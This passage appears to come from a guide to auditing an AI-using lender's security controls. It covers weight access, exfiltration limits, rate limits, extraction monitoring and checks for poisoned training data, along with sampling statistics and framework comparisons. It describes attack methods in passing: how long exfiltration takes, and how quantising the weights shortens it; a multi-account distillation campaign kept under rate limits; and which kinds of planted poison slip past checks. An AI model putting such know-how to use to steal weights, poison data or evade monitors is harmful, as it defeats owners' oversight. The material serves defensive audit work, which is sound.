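| **Access to weights.** An account may read the weights only with an approved ticket, for at most 90 days | 46 accounts that had access at any time in the year, including to backups | Permission history and read log from the storage system; tickets | Match all 46 accounts to tickets; search all storage for unlisted copies | An account kept access to the backups for 34 days after its ticket expired | Who could read the known copies and who approved it, but not what approved people did with them |
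| **Outbound transfers.** Training servers may send out 50 MB a day in total, and live servers 200 MB | Every route out of the nine servers; 365 daily totals | Firewall rules and their history; network map; alerts | Send out random data from each server, quickly and slowly | A server added in August bypasses the limit | Whether the limit worked on the routes and at the speeds tested |
| **API rate limits.** 5,000 requests a day for each key and 80,000 for all keys | 62 keys, three versions of the API and 11 changes to the settings | Settings and their history; request log | Exceed both limits on every version; examine all 11 changes | An engineer raised one client's limit and restored it 19 days late | Whether any key exceeded its limit, but not whether a client extracted the model below it |
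| **Query monitoring.** An analyst decides on every alert within two working days | 180 alerts | Alerts, decisions and the program's running times | Check the dates of all 180; read a sample of decisions; simulate a campaign | Nine late decisions while the analyst was on leave | How staff handled alerts, but not how many real campaigns raised none |
| **Approval of training data.** The data lead approves each change before it enters the dataset | 1,200 changes | Version history, tickets and hashes | Match a random sample of 25 to tickets | The data lead approved a change the day after it entered the dataset | How many approvals could be missing, but not whether the approved data was clean |
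| **Checks for poisoned samples.** Before each training job, a program scores all new messages, and reviewers read those it flags plus 1,000 at random | Seven training jobs | Program output, reading lists and removed messages | Run the program again on all seven datasets; plant marked messages | Reviewers read only 400 random messages before one job | Whether the checks took place, and what share of each planted kind they caught |

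The auditor has to draw each population from a system that would also include cases where the control failed. HITRUST's *Population & Sampling* gives the example of an assessor who picks computers from an antivirus program's list and so never finds one without antivirus software. The auditor therefore takes the 1,200 changes from the storage system's version history rather than the tickets.

HITRUST's single test of an automated control is enough if nobody has changed the rate limit, but the lender's engineers changed the settings 11 times. With a complete request log, the auditor can count each key's accepted requests for every day and compare all 22,630 totals with the limits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, has an evidence standard, *AS 1105*, that suggests testing every item instead of a sample when an automated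 procedure can cover them all.

The outbound limit could pass every test and still be too loose. At 50 megabytes a day, a thief on a training server would need 320 days to send out the whole file. The live servers normally send about 120 megabytes of answers a day, which leaves a thief 80 megabytes a day, enough to send the file in 200 days. If the thief first rounded the weights from 16 bits to 4, those times would fall to 80 and 50 days. The auditor should report this as a design weakness, even if the firewall enforced the limit all year.

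HITRUST's assessor may give full marks for implementation to a control that had no occasion to operate, but must first confirm this with more than an interview. A year without alerts could mean that the lender's monitoring program had nothing to detect, or that it crashed in January. To tell which, the auditor needs a record of when the program was running and a test request that should trigger an alert.

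### Sampling 1,200 dataset changes

The auditor picks 25 of the 1,200 changes at random and finds a valid approval for each. HITRUST requires a sample of at least 25 items for any population of 250 or more, according to *Successful Sampling for HITRUST Certification*, a guide by the assessment firm Wolf & Company.

If a share p of all the changes lacked approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 contained none of them would be (1 − p)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

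p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

At 95% confidence, up to about 11% of the 1,200 changes, or about 135, could lack approval. This is an upper limit; the best estimate from a clean sample is zero. However, a lender that had skipped 135 approvals would still produce a clean sample in about one audit out of 20.

With 59 clean changes, the same calculation gives about 5%. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard, uses nearly the same example, with 60 items and no exceptions. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces figures from an AICPA guide, including figures for samples with exceptions.

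| Changes examined | Exceptions | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Equivalent in 1,200 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 135 |
| 25 | 1 | 17.7% | 212 |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 92 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | 56 |

The number of changes the auditor should examine depends on the failure rate they can accept. PCAOB suggests a rate of 5% or less when an auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support the sample's results. HUD, the US housing department, lists a minimum of 25 items for attributes of low importance, at 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 10%. Its minimum for important attributes with a tolerable rate of 5% is 65 items. A sample of 25 is too small if the lender's approvals are its main protection against poisoned data.

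Population size hardly affects these limits, so a sample of 25 clean changes would give roughly the same limit for 12,000 changes as for 1,200. HITRUST nevertheless allows smaller samples from smaller populations. If the lender had combined its work into 100 large changes, the minimum sample would be ten, and if all ten were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 25%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose items at random. HITRUST accepts "haphazard" selection, in which the assessor picks items without a system. Bradley University's *Intro to Sampling and Attribute Sampling* (1999) lists this method as unsuitable for statistical samples, because people may unconsciously avoid certain items.

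Failures often occur together. Suppose the data lead took two weeks off and nobody approved the 50 changes made during the absence. A random sample of 25 would miss all of them about a third of the time. The auditor can look up when the data lead was away and also examine the changes from those two weeks, but can't project the result to the rest of the year. OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for US bank examiners, has the same rule for samples chosen by judgement.

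Under PCAOB's rule, an auditor ordinarily counts a sampled change as an exception if the lender can't find its ticket. HITRUST tells assessors to replace a sampled item they can no longer test, such as a decommissioned computer. An auditor who applied HITRUST's rule to missing tickets would remove the failures that the sample is supposed to find.

### Approved data can still be poisoned

For each of the 25 changes, the auditor checked that a ticket existed, that the data lead approved it in time and that its hash matched the data. These checks don't cover the data's contents, so the auditor could find all 1,200 approvals in order and still not know whether the data was clean. An auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a problem that the procedure isn't suited to find, which the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk.

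A missing approval doesn't show that the data was poisoned, either. An engineer may have corrected 30 misspelt names and forgotten the ticket.

The failure rates also count changes, while poisoned data is counted in messages. One change may contain a single message or 10,000, so 5% of the changes could hold almost any share of the data. Even if every change were the same size, 5% of them would contain 5,000 of a quarter's 100,000 new messages, 20 times the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The auditor should therefore examine all the largest changes individually, and use the separate reading sample to check whether the messages themselves are clean.

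### Six strengths of evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using the daily request limit as an example.

| Evidence | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The head of platform engineering says the limit is 5,000 | The speaker may be mistaken or lying |
| Policy | An approved document requires the limit | Nobody may have set it |
| Screenshot | The settings page shows 5,000 | It shows one moment and perhaps one version of the API |
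| System-generated record | The gateway's log covers every request of the year | Someone may have edited it, or it may omit a route |
| Auditor's own repetition | The auditor recounts the requests and sends 5,001 from a test key | The limit may work but fail to stop an attacker |
| Adversarial test | A tester tries to get 20,000 answers in a day by any agreed means | A different attacker may succeed where the tester failed |

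Much of this order follows from the PCAOB's general rules, which treat evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtained it directly or it came from a knowledgeable source outside the company. Under the same rules, interviews with staff are not enough to show that a control is effective. HITRUST's *Testing Approach* also requires further evidence when an assessor has only asked questions.

Screenshots are probably the easiest of these to overrate. HITRUST's *Working Papers* classes them as observed information, along with data centre visits. But an emailed screenshot could come from a test system, whereas an auditor who watches an engineer open the settings page knows which system it belongs to. PCAOB also notes that any observation covers only the time it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched.

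A system-generated record covers the whole year, but its reliability depends on who can change it. If the engineer who can lift a client's limit can also edit the log, the auditor needs a second source, such as the client's invoices. According to HITRUST's *Testing Evidence FAQs Examples*, assessors must submit the evidence for every sampled item because HITRUST's reviewers repeat the scoring. Repeating the scoring guards against careless assessment but doesn't establish that the record itself is true.

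An adversarial test is the only one of the six that directly addresses the control's design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests because penetration testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses, which a checklist doesn't require. But a tester who fails to get round the limit in October hasn't shown that it worked in March, so the auditor also needs the log. More screenshots wouldn't replace the test or the log, since the PCAOB warns that collecting more evidence can't make up for its poor quality.

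### A simulated extraction campaign

The auditor hires a tester to extract the lender's model through its API, with the lender's written consent:

1. The tester opens four client accounts through the ordinary sign-up process, with different company names and payment cards. Only the head of legal and one director know about the test.
2. Each account sends 1,000 invented customer messages a day for 30 days, well below the limit of 5,000. The tester collects 120,000 answers.
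3. The tester trains a copy on the answers after every 20,000 and measures how often it agrees with the lender's model on 2,000 new messages.
4. For comparison, the tester trains another model on publicly available messages, without using any of the lender's answers.
5. The auditor records the date of any alert, the analyst's decision and the number of answers collected by then. Afterwards the tester deletes the copies.

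Suppose the comparison model agrees with the lender's model on 81% of the new messages, while the copy agrees on 91% after 40,000 answers and 93% after 120,000. The attacker gets most of the benefit in the first ten days. An alert on day 24 would be of little use, but it would still pass as a success in a report that recorded only "campaign detected". The auditor and the lender should agree before the test that an alert counts only if it comes before the 40,000th answer. They can't know that number in advance, but they could get it from a trial run on a private copy of the API.

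The analyst must not know when the test begins. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments where the audited company can't watch or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare for them specifically. The lender can't hide traffic on its own gateway, so the test depends on two people keeping it secret.

### Marked messages in the training data

To test the checks for poisoned samples, the auditor sends 75 harmless messages through the contact form over six weeks. There are 25 of each kind:

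- random characters;
- ordinary complaints that all contain the same odd reference number;
- plain prose claiming that payments to a fictional company are always safe.

Each message comes from a fictional customer whose number lies in a range the lender has never used. The auditor gives the list of numbers to an engineer outside the data team. After the checks and before training, a program removes every message from a customer on the list. The auditor tests this program beforehand because a leftover message could affect the model. The program finds messages by customer number because the lender's software might change their spacing or format, and their hashes would then no longer match.

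The auditor then counts how many messages the checks caught before the program removed the rest. For each message that got through, the auditor asks the data team to trace which account it came from and when it arrived, which also tests the provenance records.

Suppose the checks catch all 25 random messages, 21 of 25 complaints and 6 of 25 plain false claims. They catch 52 of 75 messages overall, or 69%, but that figure depends on the mix. If the auditor had sent 55 random messages and ten of each other kind, the same checks would have caught about 66, or 88%. An auditor should therefore report the rate for each kind separately and distrust a single detection rate.

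### What a few trials can support

The formula for clean approvals also works for detections. If a monitoring system detects a share r of campaigns, it detects three out of three with probability r^3. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 0.37, so three detections out of three are compatible with a system that misses almost two-thirds of such campaigns. The table gives the lowest detection rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

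| Result | Lowest compatible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 campaigns | 5% |
| 3 of 3 campaigns | 37% |
| 10 of 10 campaigns | 74% |
| 25 of 25 random messages | 89% |
| 21 of 25 complaints with the reference number | 67% |
| 6 of 25 plain false claims | 11% |

A month-long campaign is expensive, so the lender might run three a year. Detecting all three wouldn't be enough to show that the lender detects most extraction. Missing one would be more informative, because it would prove that at least one kind of campaign gets through.

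Larger trials also need a margin above the promised rate. If the lender promises to catch 80% of planted messages and catches 83 of 100, its true rate could be as low as about 76%. It would have to catch at least 87 of 100 to support the promise at 95% confidence.

These limits assume independent trials. The 25 complaints share a reference number, so a reviewer who notices it once may search for it and find the others. The auditor would learn more if each complaint had a different reference number. Adding trials doesn't test the checks against kinds of attack that the auditor didn't try, and a real attacker would choose one that the checks are likely to miss.

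### Logs deleted for privacy

The lender's request log contains its clients' correspondence, so the lender deletes the text after 30 days and keeps only the account, time and length of each request for the full year. The auditor can recount requests for any month, but can look for near-identical messages across accounts only in the last 30 days. HITRUST requires assessors to cover at least 90 days when they test events over time, so 30 days of text would not be enough.

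Keeping all the text longer would expose more people if someone stole the log. The monitoring program could instead save the few requests behind each alert. It could also store a keyed hash of every request, so that nobody without the secret key could test guesses about the text. Identical requests from different accounts would have the same hash, but a distiller could avoid a match by changing one word.

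Lawfully deleting the text removes the evidence that the monitoring worked, although the deletion itself is not a monitoring failure. The auditor's conclusion should state the period for which the text was available.

### Suppliers that refuse access

The lender rents its servers and downloaded its base model, so other companies hold some of the evidence. The cloud provider may offer a SOC 2 report but not allow a site visit, and the model's developer may not respond to requests. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that a customer's audit planning includes a risk assessment of its upstream providers. The lender might satisfy that step by carefully documenting its unanswered requests, even though they provide no evidence about the base model.

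Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when an audited company refuses access without a good reason. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but it is less fair when the lender's supplier is the one that refuses. The auditor could instead state plainly that the conclusion excludes the supplier's controls, and test what the lender can do itself, such as scanning the downloaded weights for backdoors.

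Suppliers have legitimate secrets, but they can share them with auditors under safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the supplier's premises, giving them monitored devices, and using "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The two sides can also run a test inside protected hardware without showing each other their data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.

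Even well-known evaluators often lack such access. Brundage and colleagues report that, up to December 2025, most assessors of frontier models had only the same access as ordinary users, and that companies granted more through confidential contracts. A small lender has much less bargaining power, so its best chance to obtain audit rights is before it signs its own contract.

### Training runs that nobody can repeat

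The auditor can rerun the poisoning checks, but repeating the training is less conclusive. Training usually involves random choices and calculations whose order varies between runs, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. If the auditor repeated the fine-tuning, the hash of the new weights would probably not match the original, and the auditor couldn't tell from the mismatch whether someone had used different data.

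The lender can afford to train the model twice more and compare how all three models behave. Suppose the two new models agree with each other on 97% of 2,000 messages, and each agrees with the live model on about the same share. This would be fair evidence that the live model came from similar data, but like other ordinary tests, it would not reveal a backdoor.

A frontier developer can't repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars just for an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors instead repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The lender's auditor needs this confirmation too, because an extraction test has limited value if the lender replaces the model the next week. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding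 remains valid. For the lender, these would include the model's hash and the versions of the gateway settings and poisoning checks.

### Auditors without machine-learning skills

An experienced security auditor can match accounts to tickets without knowing how a language model works, but may accept an extraction test that used only 50 queries or fail to ask whether the planted messages resembled a real attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for particular tasks and remain responsible for the result.

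The lender's own engineers could explain the tests, but they also built the controls. The PCAOB wrote its rules on relying on a company's specialist for fields other than accounting and information technology, but the steps are still useful here. The auditor would ask about the engineers' qualifications and ties to the lender, test the data they used, and judge whether their methods and assumptions are reasonable. If an engineer says the checks catch 90% of poisoned messages, the auditor should ask who wrote the test messages.

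Outside skills add to an audit's cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest of their four levels of frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next about $1 million or more. The lender's audit would be much smaller, although it borrows methods from the second level, such as repeating the company's own tests. An audit at that level can expose negligence and selectively chosen results but not sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels address deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider them not yet feasible.

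### How the frameworks compare

The auditor had to choose almost every pass mark in the lender's audit, because none of the frameworks sets a detection rate for poisoning or a limit on extraction. Several do require tests. HITRUST calls for at least yearly security assessments of the AI system, such as red teaming or penetration tests, that consider AI-specific threats including poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix requires a yearly independent assessment, and its auditor confirms that the assessment covered the training environment and data pipelines.

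| Framework or regime | Names the threat | Sets a threshold | Demands testing | Requires an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST AI certification | Yes, both model theft and data poisoning | No detection rate or output precision; some deadlines | Yes, including yearly security assessments; no set method | Yes |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Yes, both | Mostly how often to act | Yes; extraction and poisoning tests are examples | For a Level 2 listing, but not Level 1 |
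| NIST SP 800-53 overlays (outline) | Both, but no identifier for weight theft | Mostly left to the organisation | Exfiltration tests, but no specific extraction test | Depends on the programme that applies the catalogue |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 | Neither | The organisation sets its own | Auditors test the chosen controls; no attack test required | Yes |
| EU AI Act Article 15 and ETSI EN 304 223 | Article 15 names data poisoning but not model theft; ETSI addresses poisoned data, weights and reverse engineering | No | Signed test reports under the Act; security tests before release under ETSI | Not for most high-risk uses in Annex III; ETSI only recommends independent testers |
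| Rules on frontier models' weights | Weight theft, but not data poisoning | The developer sets its own goals | Illinois auditors assess controls; no set attack test | Yes in Illinois; no in California or New York |
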